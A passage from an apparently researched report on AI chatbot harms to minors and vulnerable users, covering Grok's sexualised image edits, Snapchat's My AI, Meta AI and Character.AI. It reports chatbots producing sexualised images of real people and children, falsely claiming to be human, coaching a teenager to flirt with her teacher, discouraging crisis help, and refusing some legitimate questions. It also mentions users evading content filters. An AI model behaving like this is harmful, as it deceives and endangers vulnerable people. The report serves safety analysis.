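Another random sample would have given slightly different counts. For rare events, the standard error of a count is about the square root of the count, which for 101 is 10. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 81 to 121 sampled images. Multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images of children, or about 20% either way. The larger estimate is much more precise, with an interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million, or 1% either way.

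These intervals account only for sampling error. The researchers classified the images with an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini. Red Hot Cyber gives its F1 score as 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that are correct with the share of relevant images that the model finds. Classification errors on that scale could change the estimate of three million by much more than sampling error does. For the images of children, the researchers checked by hand that the subjects were clearly minors. This check removes false positives but does not recover children misclassified as adults, so classification errors are more likely to make the estimate of 23,300 too low than too high. That estimate also excludes an estimated 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

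The researchers defined "sexualised" broadly. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the definition covered photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. The researchers did not take the prompts into account, so they could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok had generated from a text description. They also could not tell whether a depicted person had consented, or had been wearing a swimsuit in the original. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims, and an unknown share of the images were harmless.

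### Why the *New York Times* figure is lower

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images (41%) were sexualised images of women. They started from 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model picked out the images of women, a second classified those as sexual or not, and the journalists checked a selection by eye.

The two studies covered slightly different periods, but they differ mainly in whom they counted. The *New York Times* counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted men and children. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts the number of women in the Center's estimate at almost two million, about 43% of all the images. In Bouchaud's sample, mostly from the week before, 53% of images showed people in minimal attire and 81% of those people appeared to be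 women, which also gives about 43%. The three analyses used different software and their results were within a few points of each other, so the scale of the problem is not in serious doubt.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a lower count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with an average of about 270,000 in the Center's estimate. Differences in the day and the definition could account for the gap.

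These studies cover only images the @Grok account posted publicly. The Canadian commissioner asked xAI how many harmful deepfakes its standalone service had made, and the company said it had no reliable way to tell.

### What stayed online

On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X. If the same share of all such images remained, about 6,700 were still up a week after the first restrictions. One of the images still up was a selfie a schoolgirl had taken before school, altered to show her in a bikini. According to Engadget, people could still open some pictures at their direct web address after the post was removed.

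X removed far fewer posts in response to complaints. By 6 March it had taken down 126 posts as abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. X had about 8.8 million daily users there, so either few Canadians appeared in the pictures or few of them reported what they found. Someone without an account might never learn that a picture of them had been posted.

The problem also continued after the surge. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk* reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images of children before X tightened its rules, some from photographs of known abuse victims. It also reports that the *New York Times* found more than 75 previously flagged abuse images on X between January and June, though these were not necessarily made by Grok. X replied that it had acted against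 780,000 accounts in the previous month and had sent 1.3 million images to the American clearing house for child abuse reports during the year, leading to 543 arrests. Those numbers suggest real enforcement, but they do not show how much X misses. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, points out that non-consensual AI images on X go well beyond those that Grok makes.

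### Grok and teenage users

On 27 January, Common Sense Media (2026) declared Grok unsafe for teenagers, and Robbie Torney, who heads its AI assessments, called it "among the worst we've seen". Its testers used teen accounts on the mobile app, the website and @Grok. Grok did not reliably recognise them as minors, so they could reach adult features such as companion characters designed for erotic role-play. Even with "Kids Mode" on, it produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. It also responded badly to signs of serious mental illness, and built on users' delusions without prompting.

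Most of these faults come from the model or from weak age assurance, and would be dangerous in a private app too. On X, a teenager's exchange with @Grok, or a fake picture of her, can also reach a huge audience at once. Even a better Kids Mode would not stop a stranger from asking @Grok to alter her photograph.

### Whom the companies hold responsible

xAI first answered press questions with the words "legacy media lies", as Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reported. X's safety team then put the responsibility on users. Anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, it warned, would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. After the second round of restrictions, X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

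The companies made the same case to the Canadian commissioner, arguing that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The argument has some merit, because users chose the photographs and wrote the instructions, and in many places they were committing a crime. The commissioner replied that the companies were accountable for what the tool produced because they had built it, hosted it and offered it commercially. The design of @Grok strengthens the commissioner's case, because an account operated by xAI published the images, whereas someone who fakes a picture with ordinary editing software has to publish it himself. xAI saw no need to assess @Grok's privacy risks separately because it considered @Grok only "an alternative means of access" to existing services.

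Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, and regulators including Ofcom in the United Kingdom and the European Commission opened investigations. Several people have sued. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the case of a Wisconsin woman who alleges that someone used Grok to make explicit images from her middle-school graduation photograph, taken when she was 14. xAI still says that users, not the company, generated such images. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the company told the Associated Press in November that those who try to make abuse material should be "prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law".

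### Grok in late 2026

On X, Grok appears to undress people in public replies much less often than it did in January. The best recent evidence is a WIRED investigation, which IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described in June. Researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced such edits of real people, and that fewer were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the restrictions, which is a good sign. X reported in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but the Canadian commissioner objected that the company had not disclosed the original number.

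The standalone service remains more permissive. WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to grok.com creations and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier, so material from grok.com was still reaching X. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material disappeared soon afterwards. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude all refused WIRED's prompts, while Google's Gemini refused one and carried out another.

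By June xAI had told the Canadian commissioner that it had also improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing, stopped non-paying users from making pictures in the standalone service's Imagine tab, and limited how many they could make in its chat tab. The commissioner acknowledged the effort but found that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. The companies declined to suspend Grok Imagine in the meantime but agreed to yearly outside audits.

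Sexual material still accounts for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to a report relayed by Bell (2026) in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*. Much of this may involve imaginary adults, which Musk has said Grok is supposed to allow. The filters therefore have to pick out real people and children from a large volume of permitted nudity, which is harder than blocking all nudity.

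The evidence for the autumn is thinner. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, they alleged that X's January statements about its fixes were misleading, partly because people could still make such images on the standalone app and website. Both states rely heavily on press reports about the original episode, so their complaints provide little evidence of how Grok behaves now. In August, xAI released a new model with more precise editing for the website and the iPhone app, according to iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026). WIRED's tests predate that model, so they may no longer reflect what the standalone service will do with a stranger's photograph.

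## Chatbots built into messaging apps: Snapchat's My AI and Meta AI

My AI is a chatbot inside Snapchat. Meta AI is an assistant inside Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, and it also has its own app. Both mostly answer in private, apart from Meta AI's public feed of conversations. Strangers therefore generally can't use the replies to find and message the user, whereas they can with @Grok or in Midjourney's channels. The added risks come from putting a chatbot in an app that teenagers already use to talk to their friends.

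### What the messaging app adds

A teenager has to find and install a standalone chatbot, and a parent who checks the teenager's phone may notice the new app. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* points out that teenagers who use Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook already have Meta AI without installing anything, and eSafety Commissioner's *Meta AI* treats its being built into Meta's existing apps as the main difference from assistants such as ChatGPT. Teenagers also see built-in chatbots very often. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that children in Utah check Snapchat more than 70 times a day, according to figures the state obtained from Snap, the app's owner.

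Users may also trust the bot more because it appears among people they know. Common Sense Media found Meta's bots listed among real accounts in Instagram's direct messages. Snap markets My AI as a "friend" and lets users choose its name, appearance and personality, according to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand*, which opened the state's 2025 lawsuit against the company. Utah cites research that children often tell friendly AI systems more than they would tell a person. That research is about how the AI behaves, so it does not show how much the bot's place in the chat list matters. Researchers would have to compare the same bot in a chat list and in a separate app to find out.

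The host platform also has information that a new standalone app lacks, such as the user's stated age, her friends and often her location. This can make a chatbot safer or more intrusive. A platform with years of account history is more likely to spot a 14-year-old who claims to be 20, and can give her a stricter version of the bot. It can also pass her location to the bot when she thinks she has hidden it.

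Finally, anyone who dislikes a standalone chatbot can delete it, but a teenager who can't remove My AI from Snapchat would have to delete the whole app and lose touch with friends there.

### My AI since 2023

Snap first offered My AI in February 2023 to subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid tier. West Virginia's attorney general, who sued Snap on 5 November 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot*, 2026), says the company opened the bot to all users on 19 April 2023. Utah's complaint dates that wider release to May, perhaps because it took several weeks to reach everyone. West Virginia alleges that the early subscribers included thousands of teenagers, and that Snap described such releases as a way to "test new features at scale".

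Snap hosts and integrates My AI but gets its models from other companies. My AI started on OpenAI's technology, and in September 2024 Snap and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would power some of its features. Snap began showing sponsored links from Microsoft's advertising business in My AI conversations in September 2023. By then, 150 million people had sent the chatbot nearly 10 billion messages.

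Snap switched My AI on for everyone and placed it at the top of the chat list, above the user's friends. Users can now clear their conversations and unpin the bot, but the Utah Division of Consumer Protection alleged in June 2025 that they still could not remove it. A warning appears at first use, but Utah's investigators found that they could skip it by restarting the app, without pressing "okay".

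In January 2024 Snap gave parents a way to stop My AI from replying to their teenager. The control is in Family Center, Snap's supervision tool, so it helps only families who have set up Family Center. Utah complains that parents had to wait eight months for the control.

Snapchat's Ghost Mode, which hides a user's position from friends on the app's map, can mislead users about whether My AI has their location. The app's description of the setting mentions only friends, and many users would take it to mean that nobody is tracking them. But according to a help page that Utah quotes, users who share their location with Snapchat also share it with My AI, "even in Ghost Mode". They can prevent this by denying Snapchat access to their location. Utah objects that Snap never tells users this in the app itself, and that its website for parents calls location sharing "Off by Default".

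Snapchat's disappearing messages could similarly mislead users about My AI. Messages between friends disappear, but conversations with My AI stay on record until the user deletes them, and Snap may use them to personalise advertising, according to SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*. SOMI, a Dutch non-profit pursuing a claim against Snap, also cites a Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34, in which 23% said they sometimes shared more with a chatbot than with the person closest to them. The survey left out younger teenagers, who may know less about what Snap keeps.

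### What testers got My AI to write

In March 2023, before My AI's general release, *The Washington Post* tested it using invented teenage users. The bot advised a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. It also suggested candles and music to a girl planning to have sex for the first time, with a 31-year-old man. (Utah gives her age as 13, West Virginia as 12.) Snap replied that the technology was experimental. West Virginia's complaint also describes a test in which the bot denied being an AI, claimed to be a 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old.

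Utah's investigators later ran their own tests on accounts registered to teenagers. One tester asked My AI whether it remembered her age, and it replied that it had no age on file. When she said she was 12, below Snapchat's minimum of 13, it kept chatting. She then said she was really eight, and it asked what she liked to do for fun. Another tester posed as a 15-year-old who wanted to flirt with her adult Spanish teacher. My AI suggested that she ask to meet him outside school and, when she wanted to "push the boundaries", gave her a line about her underwear to use on him.

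Snap had told the US Senate that it programmed My AI to consider a user's age group. My AI's reply that it had no age on file does not disprove this, because chatbots often describe their inputs wrongly. Even if the model received an age group, it failed to respond sensibly to what the child typed.

These results come from journalists and from states that are suing Snap, all of whom were looking for failures. They show what the bot could produce, but not how often it did so for real teenagers. The advice about the teacher would be as bad in a standalone app, so that failure lies mainly with the model and Snap's instructions to it. The eight-year-old's case has more to do with the platform, because only Snap could act on her account.

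### Snap's regulators and the lawsuits

UK law requires companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data before they start. On 6 October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of My AI before launching it, particularly the risks to users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering the bot in the UK until it completed an adequate assessment. Snap responded that My AI had been through a robust legal and privacy review. It then carried out a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law.

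The regulator accepted Snap's assessment of data protection risks and its measures against them, but this does not establish that My AI gives children safe advice. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has separately told Snapchat to redo its assessment of illegal content, though that demand was not specific to My AI.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came across My AI while checking whether Snap was complying with a 2014 privacy settlement. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), dated 16 January, the FTC announced that it had referred to the Department of Justice a complaint about the chatbot's alleged harms to young users. The FTC had found "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to, which is a threshold for bringing a case, not a verdict. It published no evidence. Snap said the complaint was inaccurate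 and raised free-speech concerns. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who opposed the referral, became the FTC's chair four days later. It is unclear what the Justice Department has done with the complaint since.

Utah sued Snap on 30 June 2025, alleging among other things that the company had released My AI without enough testing and misled families about its safety. The first public version of the complaint was heavily redacted, but the state released a fuller one a month later. According to Missoula Current, it quotes senior engineering managers at Snap who called the rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing, and employees who warned that the bot "can be tricked into saying just about anything". If the quotations are fair, Snap's staff knew about the problem. But the state selected the quotations, and engineers at many companies complain about launch dates.

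Snap has mostly responded to Utah's lawsuit by attacking it as a whole. A spokesperson called it an attempt to get around a court ruling against the state's social media law and to impose age checks "in ways that are unconstitutional", according to East Idaho News' *Utah sues Snapchat, claiming its features keep kids addicted*. The company said it had "no higher priority than the safety of Snapchatters", according to The Hill's *Utah accuses Snapchat of designing algorithm addictive to children*. Neither statement addresses the My AI tests. Utah's claims, like West Virginia's newer ones, remain allegations.

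### Meta AI among a teenager's friends

Common Sense Media (2025) recommended in August that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. Its testers had used teen accounts on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the standalone app. Even when they disclosed self-harm, Meta AI did not reliably offer crisis resources, and when prompted it took part in planning a joint suicide. It also refused to answer some legitimate questions about friendship and growing up.

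Besides the assistant, Meta offered *AI characters*, chatbots with invented personalities. Meta made some, such as "Big sis Billie", and users made others. The characters repeatedly claimed to be real people with families. One told a tester that it had seen her "in the hallway" and that she was pretty.

The testers found the same patterns in all four apps, including the standalone one, so most of the faults probably came from the model and Meta's instructions to it. But some of the findings matter more inside a social network. A character that claims to attend the user's school is more believable in a list of messages from schoolmates. When testers showed signs of an eating disorder, Meta AI recommended weight-loss influencers, and when they used the slang of misogynist forums, it suggested accounts to follow. On Instagram, a user can open a recommended account with one tap, and following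 it changes what they see afterwards.

Meta AI's memory made this worse. One tester mentioned that she loved her sister and liked history. When Common Sense Media exported what the system had stored about her, it found a long list of remarks about her weight and hunger but neither of those facts. The bot brought up the remarks again in later chats. The assessment does not include failure rates for such conversations.

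### What Meta has changed for teenagers

The tests came when Meta was already under pressure over its chatbots' romantic conversations with minors. In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into Meta and five other companies (Parisi, 2025, *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry*). Meta has since made several changes.

- In 2025 it promised to steer its chatbots away from simulated sexual conversations with minors, an interim measure covered in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. In October it adopted a broader aim, that its AI should give teenagers nothing that would feel out of place in a film rated 13+.
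- On 23 January 2026 it announced a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to AI characters while it built a new version. The pause also covers people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software takes for teenagers, according to an update to Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*.
- In April it began to show supervising parents the topics that their teenager had raised with Meta AI over the past seven days. The details are in Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).
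- In July it announced alerts to parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026)).
- In October it extended supervision to the standalone app and offered parents a stricter "Limited Content" setting there, as described by Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.
- In November its age detection went global. The software moves anyone it takes to be 13 to 17 into a teen account, even if they signed up as an adult (MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026)).

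As of late 2026, teenagers can use Meta's assistant but are not supposed to have access to its AI characters. Meta called the pause temporary, but it does not appear to have relaunched the characters for teenagers. Instagram has also blocked under-18s from AI Studio, where users make their own characters, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. The characters remain available to adults (Oreskovic, 2026).

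The pause is the strongest of these measures because it does not rely on parents or on a filter catching every bad reply. But Meta has to identify which users are teenagers, and a teenager whom its software misclassifies as an adult could still reach the characters.

The parental tools are weaker. They work only for families who have turned on supervision. Meta reports that the number of supervised American teenagers has more than doubled in a year, but it does not give the number. Parents see a topic such as "Health and Wellbeing" and can open it to find "mental health", but they do not see the messages. The April announcement covers Facebook, Messenger and Instagram but does not mention WhatsApp, where Common Sense Media also found failures. Fortune (2025) reported that parents could not switch the assistant off when Meta announced its controls. The 2026 additions let them monitor or restrict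 it.

Showing parents less has some merit, because a teenager with questions about her sexuality may have good reason to keep them from her family. Meta also lets her see the same list of topics that her parents see. The suicide alerts are harder to judge. For most families an alert is clearly better than silence, but if a parent's violence caused the crisis, the alert may go to that parent.

Outside pressure has produced few binding rules on the chatbots. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement with 51 attorneys general over the design of Facebook and Instagram, worth up to $17 billion according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The terms California lists include time limits, age assurance and an independent auditor, but none cover chatbots. New Mexico went to trial separately, and its attorney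 general, Raúl Torrez, says the state won "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" in court. He regrets that the national settlement lacks one (Gioino, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). In other states, Meta could probably end its pause without breaking the settlement.

### An adult who believed the bot

None of these measures would have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose case Reuters reported in August 2025. A stroke nearly a decade earlier had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He began chatting on Facebook Messenger with a chatbot called "Big sis Billie", and the conversation turned romantic. The bot repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York.

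In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and set out to meet her. His wife and daughter didn't know whom he was going to see, but they tried to stop him. While hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on his death or on why it let chatbots claim to be real people.

The fall was an accident, and one case can't establish how common such deceptions are. But his family's account shows how the messaging app contributed. He used Messenger to keep up with friends, and the bot's messages appeared there in the same form as theirs. The screen carried a small notice that AI had generated the messages, but a man with his impairment had to weigh that notice against the bot's repeated claims that it was a real woman.

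Meta has since built tools for parents, but his wife had no equivalent. Simply extending those tools to every adult with a disability would be wrong, because many would resent having a relative monitor their conversations. A model that never claimed to be human and never invited anyone to an address would have protected him, in a messaging app or a standalone one, without anyone having to identify him as vulnerable.

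### Who can prevent what

Companies that supply models to others protect minors largely through contracts. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from using its models to groom minors, expose them to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm material, promote unhealthy dieting to them, or engage in sexual role-play with them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits its own chatbot to adults but allows other companies to build products for minors. Its guidance for those companies calls for safeguards such as age verification, content filtering, monitoring and advice to users on safe use. The guidance also requires compliance with children's privacy laws and provides for audits. Under rules like these, the company that deploys a chatbot is responsible if it coaches a 15-year-old to flirt with her teacher, even if another company made the model.

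A supplier is unlikely to be able to check most of this from the messages alone, and some safeguards are available only to the host. The messages arrive from the integrator's servers, and OpenAI does not require an identifier for each end user, so it may be unable to tell that two messages came from the same child.

- It can compare a user's stated age with her behaviour on the platform, and pass an age group to the bot.
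- It decides where the bot appears and whether users can remove it.
- It can withhold location data, or ask for separate permission before sharing it with the bot.
- It can offer controls to parents, and contact someone when a user is in danger.
- It can close the account of a child who is too young to have one.

Responding to some warning signs requires the model and the host app to work together. When Utah's tester typed that she was eight, the model received the remark but had no control over the account. Snap could act on the account, but only if its software detected the remark in the chat. A supplier's test of the model would probably check only the reply, and the host's age check had taken place at sign-up, before the chat began. The same problem could arise when a teenager mentions suicide to one company's bot inside another company's app.

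Changing model suppliers creates another gap. When Snap brought in Google's models, its earlier tests of OpenAI's models became less useful for predicting what My AI would say, while the chat list and the flow of location data could stay the same. Only Snap can test how the new models behave in combination with these features.

This division of labour between companies does not explain every failure. Meta develops the model, builds the assistant and runs the apps, and its chatbots still failed Common Sense Media's tests. Having all three roles did make it easier for Meta to act once it decided to, because it could use its own age predictions to withdraw the characters from teenagers in all its apps without asking a supplier or another platform.

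Suppliers' rules on minors do not protect vulnerable adults, but rules on disclosure might. Anthropic's usage policy requires its customers to tell users of their public chatbots that they are dealing with AI. A label from the integrator or the host is not enough. In Wongbandue's case, Messenger displayed one, but the model's replies contradicted it.

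## Chatbots written by other users: Character.AI

Character.AI is a website and app where people write chatbots, called *characters*, for each other to talk to. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, and by October 2024 the site had over 20 million monthly users. The company supplies the model, the product and the platform, as Meta does with Meta AI, but it leaves most of the character writing to its users. A teenager can therefore have a private conversation with a chatbot whose personality a stranger invented, and the stranger's text influences the replies.

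### From a form to a chatbot

Users make a character by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of intimate role-play on the site, lists the form's text fields.

- The name (up to 20 letters) and the greeting (up to 4,096) are compulsory. The greeting is usually the first message in a new chat.
- The tagline (up to 50 letters) helps other people find the character.
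- The description (up to 500) gives more detail about the character.
- The definition (up to 32,000, or roughly 5,000 words) tells the model how to behave, for example by giving it a backstory and a way of talking.

The software passes this text to a language model that all the characters share. To check which fields reach the model, the researchers built 40 copies of one character and wrote its age in only one field of each. When asked how old they were, 39 copies gave the right age and one refused to answer. Even the tagline, which looks like a label for the directory, works as an instruction. Creators can't fully control the model, however. When the researchers put conflicting ages in different fields of 50 more copies, no field consistently took priority, and as the contradictions increased, the characters became more likely to give an age that appeared in none of the fields.

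A new character is public by default, so anyone can find it through the site's search. The creator can also make it private or "unlisted". An unlisted character doesn't appear in search, but anyone with the link can use it. Creators can also hide a character's definition, so a user may see a friendly name and greeting but not the pages of instructions telling the model to be jealous and controlling. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of the site's young users, reports that the site sends emails from new characters to encourage people to try more of them.

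### What the filters can miss

Character.AI can filter the text on the creation form, the model's replies, and the characters that appear in search results and recommendations.

Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that a basic keyword filter on the form blocks some slurs and profanity. Yet they found a character described as a "pedophile", a word that should be easy to block. They reported the character, but it was still on the site several months later.

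Keyword filters have more trouble with harmful characters described in acceptable words. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) revisits an investigation of characters devoted to suicide. Their profiles often advertised skills in "suicide prevention", but the characters drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One acted offended when a reporter wanted to seek help from people, and discouraged contact with a suicide hotline. Blocking the word "suicide" in profiles would have caught these characters, but also any sincerely meant to help prevent suicide.

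Moderators also can't tell much from a form about where a conversation will go. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. Blake and colleagues describe how his role-play with a *Game of Thrones* character extended into deeply personal matters. A moderator reading that character's profile would probably have seen nothing alarming.

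A filter on replies has the advantage of checking what the model writes. In Blake and colleagues' study, young users said the filter blocked harmless fantasy, such as a dragon attacking a village. They also complained that it let through sexual advances, including from a "foster father" to a user playing a 16-year-old. On Reddit, users trade tips on wording that avoids the filter.

A character also stays available after the filter blocks one of its replies. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test, recorded in a court filing, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and had a sexual exchange with Kai, a character presented as a 21-year-old. After the filter blocked one message, Kai suggested moving to a private chat, although they were already in one.

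Much less is known about filtering in search and recommendations. Removing a character from search would not stop people who already have a link from reaching it, and young people share characters on TikTok. Ranking by popularity could also steer users toward violent characters, because the most popular characters are more often violent than characters picked at random.

### What users write

For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) surveyed the site between July 2024 and January 2025. Their software started with the creators featured on the homepage, then visited the users those creators followed, the users those users followed, and so on. It collected up to five random characters from each user, about three million in all. The analysis covers the 2,135,118 greetings that were in English and longer than 50 letters.

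Many characters come from *fandoms*, the communities of fans around a book, game, series or celebrity. To count these characters, Lee and Joseph used software to pick out names in the greetings and group those that often appeared together. Language models then matched the names to fandoms, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. By a strict count, which required a full name or at least two names from the same fandom, 25.5% of the characters came from a fandom. Counting any matching name raised the share to 53.8%.

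The higher figure could include coincidences, such as an ordinary first name shared with a cartoon hero. But human checkers also found fandom characters that the software had missed, and Kieserman and colleagues put the share at 57% in their own random sample. The true figure is probably closer to half than to a quarter. Lee and Joseph consider most of the site relatively benign fan fiction.

They also found many characters that act as therapists. One called "Psychologist", whose greeting asks what brings the user there, was the ninth most used in the sample, with 197 million interactions. Kieserman and colleagues describe this figure as the number of messages exchanged, so it is far larger than the number of users. In another group of greetings, someone catches the user self-harming and comforts them. A teenager who is ashamed of self-harm may find it easier to talk there than at home, but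 they would be talking to a model that has no training in counseling and cannot visit or call.

Some characters affect people who may never have used the site. Characters based on real people, such as YouTubers, athletes and K-pop singers, account for 2.2 billion interactions. Blake and colleagues found that teenagers also based characters on people they knew, including friends and crushes. If a pupil based a character on a teacher and kept the default setting, strangers could role-play with the teacher's likeness.

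Other greetings are advertisements in which creators invite requests or promote their social media accounts. These give users a way to reach the stranger who wrote the chatbot.

The survey has large gaps. It could not include private characters or any conversations, and a software fault lost nearly 200,000 pages with long greetings. It also started from the homepage, which probably favoured popular creators. Human checkers agreed with the software's choice of theme only 69% of the time, so Lee and Joseph trust their figures for comparing themes but not for measuring how common each theme is. A count of characters is also a poor guide to what users encounter, because 1.6% of the characters received over 80% of the interactions.

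### Intimate role-play

Because of this concentration, Kieserman and colleagues studied popular and ordinary characters separately. Between April and August 2025, they collected the text of 5.76 million chatbot characters. They analysed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random, along with 2,078 Reddit posts.

| What the creator's text sets up | Most popular characters | Random characters |
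|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |

Typical examples are a mafia boss, a possessive boyfriend, or a chief executive with the user as his assistant. Romance novels use the same plots, and many readers enjoy them without wanting such a partner. The researchers make this point too, and warn against treating every dark story as a danger.

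The researchers are more worried about characters who are children. Among the popular characters with a stated age, 21% included someone aged 13 to 17. The researchers call this "an overwhelming majority", but it comes to only about 5% of all popular characters, because few have a stated age. The real share may be higher, since many of the characters are set in schools. Teenagers presumably created some of these characters themselves, but the researchers object that adults can just as easily write a child character and make it flirtatious.

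On Reddit, some users were upset when characters turned sexual without being asked, even in family scenes, but complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Users disagreed about whether the company, the character's creator or the person chatting was to blame for a bad reply.

The study covers what creators wrote, so it can't show how the characters behaved. Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether a violent description always produces a violent chatbot.

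### What young people get out of it

Blake and colleagues studied Character.AI's official Discord server, which had over 500,000 members. They analysed 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves, and 148 posts by under-18s about how they used the site, mostly from December 2024 to March 2025. Half of those who introduced themselves said they were 13 to 17, and another third gave no age. Of those under 18, 59% had created at least one character.

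The researchers sort young people's reasons for using characters into three groups.

- *Restoration* means seeking comfort or relief. Users had "comfort bots" for break-ups, period pain and exams. One user who was feeling down reported that a character had told them to talk to a friend at school.
- *Exploration* means making things up and testing limits. Teenagers credited the site with improving their writing, and one turned a role-play into three books. Others enjoyed insulting a bully or playing a villain.
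- *Transformation* means working through experiences and trying out identities. A 14-year-old preferred family characters because of "family issues", and others made copies of themselves.

Kieserman and colleagues found similar benefits described in Reddit posts by people of unknown age. One user rehearsed situations that had triggered mental health episodes, and found this safe because nobody could get hurt.

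Blake and colleagues argue that filtering should depend on why a young person wants a dark scene as well as on what it contains. A cruel character may help one teenager practise standing up to a bully but make another feel worse. However, a model has only the text to go on, and the researchers acknowledge that the problem of telling healthy experiments from worrying ones is unsolved.

These accounts are good evidence that the benefits exist, but weak evidence of whether they outweigh the harms. They come from enthusiasts whose ages nobody verified and who may not have shared their worst experiences. Even so, the enthusiasts were cautious about age. When members ran a poll on the youngest age for using the site unsupervised, 57% of about 4,000 voters chose 17, the oldest age reported.

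The Discord server also created a risk that did not involve the model. In their introductions, 15% of members aged 13 to 17 mentioned mental health problems, along with details such as their age, gender and country. An adult looking for a lonely teenager could read the channel and then try to message one privately, as on Midjourney's server.

### Harm without a stranger's character

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (April 2025) rated "social AI companions" an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. The organisation worked with experts from a Stanford mental health laboratory to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products. Testers easily drew the companions into sexual role-play, including violent acts. The companions also suggested that users harm themselves or others, and claimed to be real despite disclaimers. Testers easily got around Character.AI's protections for teenagers.

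Unlike Character.AI, Replika has no public directory of other people's characters, and each user customises a single companion. If sexual role-play and chatbots' claims to be real are common on both services, characters written by strangers can't be the only cause, and the models and the companies' own instructions must contribute too.

### Three causes in one example

An invented example can separate the effects of the model, the character and the directory. Suppose that 2,000 users a month tell a character that they feel hopeless. One character is a kindly librarian, and another is a poet whose definition says that he finds despair beautiful and is hurt when anyone else offers help. The same model plays both, and it gives a harmful reply in 0.5% of these conversations as the librarian and 20% as the poet.

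| Situation | Users with the librarian | Users with the poet | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the librarian exists | 2,000 | 0 | 10 |
| The poet exists, but few people find him | 1,960 | 40 | about 18 |
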